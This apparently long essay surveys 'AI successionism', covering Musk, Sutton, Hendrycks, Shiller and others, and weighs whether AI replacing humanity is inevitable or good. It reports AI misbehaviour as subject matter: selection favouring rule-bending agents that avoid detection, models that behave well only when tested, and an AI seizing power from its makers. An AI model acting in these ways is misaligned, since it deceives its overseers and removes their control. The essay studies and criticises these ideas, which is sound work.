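Musk's tone about humans as a "bootloader" for AI changed between 2014 and 2026. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main program and is then no longer needed. In August 2014, Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". In April 2025, he repeated the forecast without the hope. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, quotes both posts. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That goes beyond the post, in which Musk did not say whether people would survive. International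 Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he continued to warn of AI's risks.

| | Predicts succession | Accepts it | Wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Yes | No, if his last paragraph is serious | No |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| De Garis | Yes, unless the Terrans win | Yes | Yes, despite the war |
| Page, as others report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
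| Sutton | Yes | Yes | If it would improve the universe |
| Verdon | Yes | Yes | Wants more intelligence, in any material |
| Faggella | Presents it as a choice | If the AI is worthy | If the AI is worthy |
| Musk in 2014 | Thought it increasingly probable | No | No |
| Musk in 2026 | Yes | Apparently | Unclear |

People who want successors also disagree about who those successors should be. Émile Torres, a critic of the whole movement, points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. Ordinary humans might disappear in that future too.

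### Whether AI systems evolve

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even life. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems meet all three.

AI systems clearly vary because companies train them differently and customers give them different instructions, although millions of running copies of a model may be identical. Inheritance is looser than in animals. A new model may get its code, training data and methods from an older one, but its developers can also copy a good idea from a rival or discard whatever they dislike. As for reproduction, companies run more copies of popular models and retire the rest.

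AI evolves in Lewontin's sense, but so do cars. Car designs vary, new models inherit most of their parts from earlier ones, and manufacturers build more of whatever sells. The important question is which characteristics this kind of selection favours.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones. He calls an AI system selfish if it extends its own influence with little regard for people, whatever it feels or intends. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first agent can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build perfectly considerate systems, those systems could lose to less considerate ones.

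A small advantage is enough if there are many generations. Suppose 1% of agents bend the rules and these agents spread 5% faster per generation than the others. After n generations, the ratio of rule-benders to honest agents is

(1/99) × 1.05^n

which reaches 1 after about 94 generations. That would take more than 2,000 years in a species that reproduces every 25 years, but only about eight years if companies replaced their agents every month.

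Inspections could make selection favour agents that follow the rules. If inspectors caught and withdrew a tenth of the rule-benders in each generation, the multiplier would fall from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945. After 94 generations, only about one agent in 20,000 would bend the rules. Hendrycks accepts that people could change the direction of selection, and proposes limits on what AI systems may do, better design of their motives, and institutions that reward cooperation.

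### Dogs and rice weeds

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development looks more like the breeding of dogs than like life in the wild. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. Wild evolution has no foresight, so whatever reproduces best spreads. The more that intelligent people direct the process towards qualities they want, the less Darwinian it becomes. Breeders made dogs friendly and obedient, and developers could do the same with AI. Boudry thinks this holds even in a highly competitive race, according to the Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*

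Both critics acknowledge the danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature. He writes in *The Selfish Machine*, an online summary of their paper, that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

Domestication is the better comparison for now, because a company can retrain a model, refuse to release it or delete it, and customers rarely want an assistant that ignores them. Cheating rates also varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers strongly influence how their models behave.

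But breeders can select only for what they notice. For centuries, farmers in Asia pulled up any weed they could tell apart from rice. The barnyard grass that looked most like rice survived, so the farmers unintentionally bred a weed that was harder to spot. Similarly, developers who discard every model that misbehaves in tests could end up with models that behave well only in tests. That risk grows as models get better at recognising tests.

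Breeders also select for their own benefit, and other people may be harmed as a result. Car buyers have favoured heavier vehicles, which protect the people inside but are more dangerous to everyone else on the road. A business might pay for an agent perfectly obedient to its owner and ruthless towards competitors. Such an agent would be domesticated but still have many of the traits Hendrycks fears.

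If AI systems took over the research that produces new AI, they would be doing part of the breeder's job, which dogs have never done. Human preferences would then guide selection only as far as those systems followed them. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends on people keeping control of AI development, and is much weaker as a reason to think they will.

### What "more evolved" could mean

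Even if AI systems evolve, this does not make them a higher stage of life. Biologists measure fitness by how well an organism survives and reproduces in a particular environment. Tapeworms have lost their guts and many cave fish their eyes, yet both are well adapted to where they live. A bacterium alive today has as long a line of ancestors as a person does. "More evolved" could mean "more changed" or "better suited to present conditions", but neither gives one creature the right to take another's place.

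Over the history of life, the most complex organisms have become more complex. Stephen Jay Gould argued that this doesn't require a drive toward complexity, because life began near the simplest possible form and had far more room to become complex than to become simpler. He also noted that most organisms remained bacteria. Other biologists think natural selection often does favour greater complexity or intelligence. Even so, a past tendency would not show what ought to happen next. Mammals took over from the large dinosaurs after an asteroid hit the Earth, so their success is weak evidence that they were more advanced.

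Davis argues in Arena that humanity might have a purpose nobody designed, just as a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it: "man evolved to mine the silicon". The comparison fails because finches have such beaks only because earlier finches that could crack nuts left more offspring, and no early humans left more offspring because their descendants would one day build superintelligence. Building it therefore can't explain why people exist, though it may be the most important thing they ever do.

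Verdon appeals to physics. He claims that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and cites a result in thermodynamics known as the Crooks theorem. In simplified form, it says

P(change)/P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy that the change produces and k is a constant of nature. This explains why a broken egg never reassembles itself. However, it compares a change with its own reversal and does not rank one possible future against another, so it gives no reason to expect intelligence to win. Nor does producing entropy make something advanced. A forest fire releases stored energy much faster than a living forest does.

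Sutton's own account hardly involves natural selection. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. He calls people, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. In his view, AI begins an age of design, in which systems may never replicate. If he is right, AI would be closer to the end of evolution by natural selection than to its next step, and AI's character would depend on what its designers chose.

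### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel an argument with four premises:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that decides how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

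He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the second possibility might leave people's descendants in charge. Patel accepted all four premises.

Countries can agree on a single prohibition without a world government. Under a 1987 treaty, every country agreed to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have stopped making nearly all of them. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. But governments have been promising to limit greenhouse gases since 1992, and emissions have kept rising. AI looks more like fossil fuels than like the ozone chemicals, because it is very profitable and has no cheap substitute. That makes coordination difficult, but Sutton's argument holds only if coordination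 is impossible.

He also argues against attempts to coordinate. In a 2025 speech, he criticised calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals as "centralized control", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. If people took his advice, they would coordinate less, which would make his premise that they won't act together more accurate.

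The second premise is stronger than the argument requires. Companies have built systems that prove famous conjectures without understanding how those systems work, so they may reach superintelligence without understanding it either. This possibility undermines one of Sutton's reasons for optimism, which is that people will understand the intelligence they design and can therefore change it.

AI could advance beyond the human level, but whether it reaches superintelligence depends partly on what people choose. The third premise therefore assumes that no ban or agreed limit will work, which is the point in dispute.

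The last premise fits the history of humans and gorillas, but it fits human societies poorly. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb could not decide how governments used it. A newborn baby has almost no ability to plan, yet its parents spend years of work and much of their money on it because they care about it. Power depends on goals, laws and positions as well as intelligence. A large enough gap in intelligence might outweigh the other factors, but the outcome would still depend on the more intelligent system's goals.

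Sutton calls the four premises "clear and sure to happen". If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is high enough to be very important, but it would not make succession inevitable. Sutton also sets no deadline, so his argument is consistent with succession in twenty years or in two thousand. The longer wait would give people far more time to decide what they wanted and to learn how to get it.

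Even if succession were certain, it could still be bad. Death is certain, but people are right to prefer dying at ninety to dying at thirty. Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be bad. Patel pointed out to him that Nazis were human too, and that calling AI our offspring would not make it safe to give power to offspring like them. Patel also compared the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik one, and said he would want to know which kind of change he was agreeing to.

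Sutton replied that people should not feel entitled to decide the universe's future, but he agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with inevitability. If most people refused, a voluntary succession would not happen, and an inevitable one would not be voluntary. (Whether replacement could be good at all is the subject of the next section.)

### The New York symposium

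In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox sent a reporter, Sigal Samuel, who had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did members of think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "cosmic questions", and the audience applauded loudly.

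Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. The biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. There is better evidence that it is influential than that many people hold it. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. But people who attended the symposium did not necessarily agree with the view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably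 the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that the audience was unusual.

Other observers think successionists are few. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says they are small in number but hold very influential positions. He has heard AI researchers complain at dinners and parties that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it, but she doesn't think this view is common. This evidence is anecdotal, and it fits a small, well-connected group better than a mass movement.

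### Why the idea attracts people

Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism by treating ideas as things that evolve. People alter ideas as they repeat them, and some versions spread faster than others. An idea that relieves a painful conflict has an advantage, whether or not it is true.

People who build AI have several such conflicts, he argues. Nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, but many builders know the case that AI could be catastrophic and still work to speed it up. It is sad to think that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, and frightening to think that they may kill everyone. Most people have also learned to associate new technology with progress, and nobody wants to be on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all these tensions by letting builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, and the end of humanity as a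 good outcome.

Kulveit thinks the idea draws on older themes, including contempt for human cruelty, the fight against prejudice and the love of one's children. These older sources help his account, because Butler and Moravec were writing long before anyone at an AI company had guilt to ease. Chatbots may now help spread gentler versions of the idea, since some talk to users about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution.

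A reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could tell a similar story about people who fear AI. The complaint is fair, since believing in a coming catastrophe can also make someone feel heroic, and a comforting belief may still be true. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

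He does give one direct argument that withstands the objection. Successionists often argue that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had shown that whatever form is likely to arrive soon would be good. Even if a much wiser humanity might choose successors after centuries of thought, it does not follow that people should welcome whatever a few competing companies build first.

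His psychological explanation can also be tested. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as human-level AI approaches. If he is right, successionism should be more common among AI researchers than among otherwise similar engineers, and repeated surveys should show it rising fastest inside the leading companies.

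## Whether it would be good for AI to replace people

There is also a serious moral argument for successionism that doesn't depend on evolution. Most people think a life goes well because of what it contains, such as happiness, understanding, friendship and achievement. If AI could have more of these than people, it is hard to say why the future should belong to people. Critics call the preference for humans speciesism, which means giving some beings' interests more weight just because of their species, much as racists do with race.

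### The impartial case for replacement

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also be free of disease and, on fast hardware, experience thousands of years of thought in one calendar year.

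AIs could also feel stronger pleasures than humans do. A few moments in a fire can stop an animal from ever reproducing again, but no single meal helps it reproduce nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance when designing AIs.

Some of these advantages concern numbers rather than the quality of any one life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being that outweighs a human with a population that outweighs a human because of its size. The distinction matters because numbers alone rarely justify replacement. For example, few people would argue that Indians should replace Icelanders because India has more than 3,000 times as many people.

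The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually arrange its own extinction. Most people think it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by ruining the climate for later generations, even though our choice also affects who will be born. If so, Shiller argues, we should also accept a small sacrifice to give later generations much better lives, whoever they turn out to be. He thinks artificial beings could be healthier, kinder and wiser than people, and use fewer resources, so he concludes that the good and decent thing would be to let them have the planet.

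Shiller rules out force and suicide, and would not forbid anyone to have children. Each generation could instead be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial beings for company. If each generation were half the size of the previous one, the population would fall from eight billion people to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 800 years.

A critic might reply that struggle and failure help make life worth living. Shiller answers that designers could include as much struggle as was good for their creations, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the human mixture of cancer, cruelty and a lifespan of about eighty years were ideal. He would accept keeping a token number of people in small communities to preserve diversity. He also admits that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

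Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues that the usual case for delaying AI is not impartial, because it depends on favouring the human species. Many people who want a delay argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which could leave no civilisation behind, but says that AI could carry on a civilisation after taking over. If the lives in it were worth as much as human lives, most of the future's value would survive.

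Barnett is right that human extinction would not automatically destroy the value of the future, but an impartial person could still want to delay advanced AI. If a civilisation could last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100,000 of its future. If work done during the delay raised the chance that AI would live well by even one percentage point, the gain would be a thousand times the loss. Barnett accepts that such an argument is possible, but says supporters of delay rarely offer evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He also points out that a delay would hurt people alive today, because AI might have cured their diseases.

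### A world without experiences

AI might do everything people do without feeling anything. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each achieving more in its field than anyone has before, with no conscious observers. He doubts such a world would have much value. He suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they could write a great novel that nobody would consciously read.

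Some philosophers think that satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, even a being that has no experiences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could be designed to want only that at least fourteen stars exist. A galaxy full of such minds would contain a vast number of satisfied desires, but it is hard to see this as an improvement on human life.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. He argues that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and that if a machine behaved as we do for similar reasons, we would be under considerable pressure to think it had similar experiences. He concedes that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know. A language model that says it is happy, or that it feels nothing, may only be repeating what it learned from human writing.

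Uncertainty about which machines have experiences is a strong reason not to let AI replace people now, but a weaker objection to replacement in principle, because scientists may one day resolve it. Anyone who would still oppose replacement after that needs another argument.

### A successor nobody chose

Shiller also assumes that designers can choose what their creations are like and leave out vices such as cruelty and prejudice. If a system seized power against its makers' wishes, that would be good evidence that they could not do this. His argument therefore does not support replacement through a loss of control.

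Scott Alexander compares two possible successors in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In his optimistic story, AI systems have political squabbles, build monuments and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic one, a machine without experiences turns the galaxy into paperclips and studies physics only to make more of them. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

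Alexander would be more willing to accept a successor that was conscious, consisted of separate individuals, cared about art, science and philosophy, and did not take over by force. He warns that these qualities might not appear on their own. Music, for example, may be a by-product of how the human brain is built, and an AI trained solely for one goal might have no use for it.

He doubts that people could solve the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. He thinks that by the time a real merger is possible, the human part may only slow the machine down.

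Barnett would answer that we know too little to assume an AI civilisation would be worse than ours, and that it might be better. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that AI would pursue something worthless, such as making paperclips. But if we don't know which outcome is more likely, we should find out before doing something irreversible.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. But they suggest preparing an AI successor that could carry on this value if a virus or climate change were about to kill everyone. Erler thinks a superintelligence that had escaped control would be unlikely to qualify as such a successor, because its makers would have built it as a tool and not as a being with value of its own.

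Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate. If he is right, people who hope for a worthy successor have as much reason to support alignment research as people who want no successor.

### The claims of people now alive

In a simple utilitarian calculation, a future being's happiness can make up for a living person's death. Many people reject this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, nobody has a duty to create happy machines, and it would be wrong to create them if doing so would harm people who already exist.

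Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, since our choices affect who will be born. They find it more plausible to give existing people's interests extra weight without letting them override everything else.

The argument from rights is a firmer defence of humanity. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Google's Larry Page would want humanity to fight back. He adds that it would be very odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. This argument seems decisive against killing people to make room for AI, which Shiller and Barnett don't defend either, but it is a much weaker objection to the population shrinking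 over centuries because people choose to have fewer children.

A small calculation shows how much depends on consciousness and on the weight given to existing people. Suppose a human future would be worth 100 units of welfare, a future of happy, conscious AI 1,000 units, and a future of unconscious AI nothing. Replacement would also cost people now alive 50 units, and that loss counts w times. If p is the probability that AI has experiences, replacement is better than a human future when

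1,000p − 50w > 100

The last column of the table includes a 25% chance that conscious AI would be miserable, an outcome valued at −1,000. This lowers the average value of a conscious AI future to 500.

| Weight on existing people's loss (w) | Replacement is better if p is above | The same, if conscious AI might be miserable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 35% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | Never |

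Two people who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions if one thinks AI has a 20% chance of being conscious and the other thinks it has a 10% chance. The result also depends on how good an AI future could be. If happy, conscious AI were worth a million units instead of 1,000, even someone with a w of 10 would favour replacement once p passed 0.06%. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit would then override the claims of everyone alive. People who believe in rights would say that no value of w can represent their view, because a right not to be killed limits what anyone may do for the sake of a better total.

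### Loyalty to one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams saw nothing wrong with favouring humans. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams denied that the universe has a point of view from which some things matter more than others. People who say that rationality matters and species does not are also choosing something that humans happen to value. Nothing suggests that rational beings are "being cheered on by the universe". Since being human matters to us too, he saw no reason to keep valuing rationality but stop valuing being human.

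He imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who concluded that the universe would be improved if we were gone. He suspected that people who reject loyalty to humanity might have to side with the aliens. Peter Singer, a philosopher known for defending animals against speciesism, accepts this. Singer writes that if a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

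Racists also appeal to loyalty. A set of notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, objects that the real question is which group loyalties are morally acceptable. One reasonable answer is that loyalty can justify protecting your own group but not abusing another. A parent, for example, may rescue their own child before a stranger's but may not take the stranger's kidney. By the same reasoning, humanity could refuse to disappear for the sake of AI but would have no right to make conscious machines suffer.

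In *why i am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares replacing humanity to replacing her family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could accept very gradual change if each generation grew out of the last and endorsed it, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas that become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

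One reader objected that people also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents and are right to resist it. That shows that a preference isn't good just because it is natural. But most people who think carefully about their violent urges reject them, while few reject their love for their families after thinking carefully about it.

Loyalty might also come to include AI. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon, and expects we would hardly mind. Grau replies that we would still count these people as human, because our everyday idea of humanity does not depend on chemistry. An AI that had lived among people for years might similarly become part of the group. Loyalty is therefore a better argument against being replaced by strangers than against sharing the world with machines people know.

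### Whether people could consent

Successionists have not asked the rest of humanity whether it wants to be replaced, and Sigal Samuel of Vox thinks the average person would probably find their views repugnant. Shiller's plan needs no vote because it lets couples decide whether to have children, but that freedom also makes it unlikely to succeed. Suppose 99% of people stopped having children, but the remaining 80 million had three per couple. If their descendants did the same, the population would be back above eight billion in about twelve generations. Humanity would die out only if virtually everyone chose to stop, or if something prevented the rest from continuing.

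Humanity could die out without people's consent if they became too poor to have children. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if companies can cheaply copy digital workers, wages may fall to what a digital mind costs to run, which could be too little to feed a person.

### Children and machines

Richard Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AI systems as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him making a similar comparison, asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

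Parents don't want an off button for their children, partly because pressing it would kill the child. Stopping an AI system may be more like giving it a general anaesthetic, because it can usually start again from a saved copy. Parents do stop small children from running into the road, and the police can stop adults from hurting people. Unlike a child, an AI system might be able to make a million copies of itself before anyone notices that something is wrong.

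Children inherit roughly the same capacity for pain, affection and shame as their parents, and then spend years learning how to live with other people. AI learns language and much of human culture from its training text, but its makers can't assume that it has those capacities or has learned to live with people. Patel argued that parents needn't plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values. When Sutton asked whether any values are universal, Patel thought not, but replied that parents can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. In this respect, the comparison with parenthood supports the case for alignment.

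Grown children may disobey their parents and reject everything they believe, but they still owe them some consideration. No country requires parents to die so that their children can have the house, and in Singapore, parents aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves can legally claim maintenance from their children.

People could also have artificial children without dying out. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own deaths. People could have that comfort while also having human grandchildren.

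Sutton's comparison is most persuasive as an argument against controlling conscious AI forever. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a conference in 2023 that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that some might be more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles. Parents give up control gradually as a child shows that it can be trusted, and people could do the same with AI.

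### Sharing the world

Coexistence could give both sides most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's whole economy.

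In the earlier calculation, suppose people keep 1% of the resources and growth makes this enough that nobody now alive loses anything. Sharing is then worth 990p + 1. If AI is certainly conscious and happy and w is 1, sharing is worth 991 and replacement 950. If AI is certainly unconscious, sharing is worth 1 and replacement −50. Sharing is better than replacement in both cases, but a wholly human future would be worth 100 in the second, which is a reason not to give machines 99% of the resources before anyone knows whether they feel anything.

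Making the arrangement last would be much harder. Digital minds could soon outnumber people and, if each had one vote, could abolish the human share. An equal basic income for everyone might fall below what a person needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or make parents set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share a vote. Similar rules for digital minds would therefore not be discrimination.

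Designers could also create digital minds that want to protect people's share. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many would object to engineering a human child's loyalties this way. They reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural set to leave alone. That is true, but by the same reasoning, a company could create minds that were content to be exploited, and their contentment would not prove that the arrangement was fair.

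People also could not enforce their share against minds far more powerful than themselves. They would have to either rely on those minds' goodwill, as in a handover, or keep some power to stop them. The safer course is to keep that power at first and extend AI's freedom as evidence about its experiences and values improves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly says that alignment may eventually require sharing the world fairly with animals and digital minds.

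People have the most freedom to settle these terms before conscious AI exists. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would outweigh their own. Once a company is running a billion conscious minds, it is too late to choose not to create them. Deleting them to make room for people would be as hard to justify as killing people to make room for the minds, because both would already exist.
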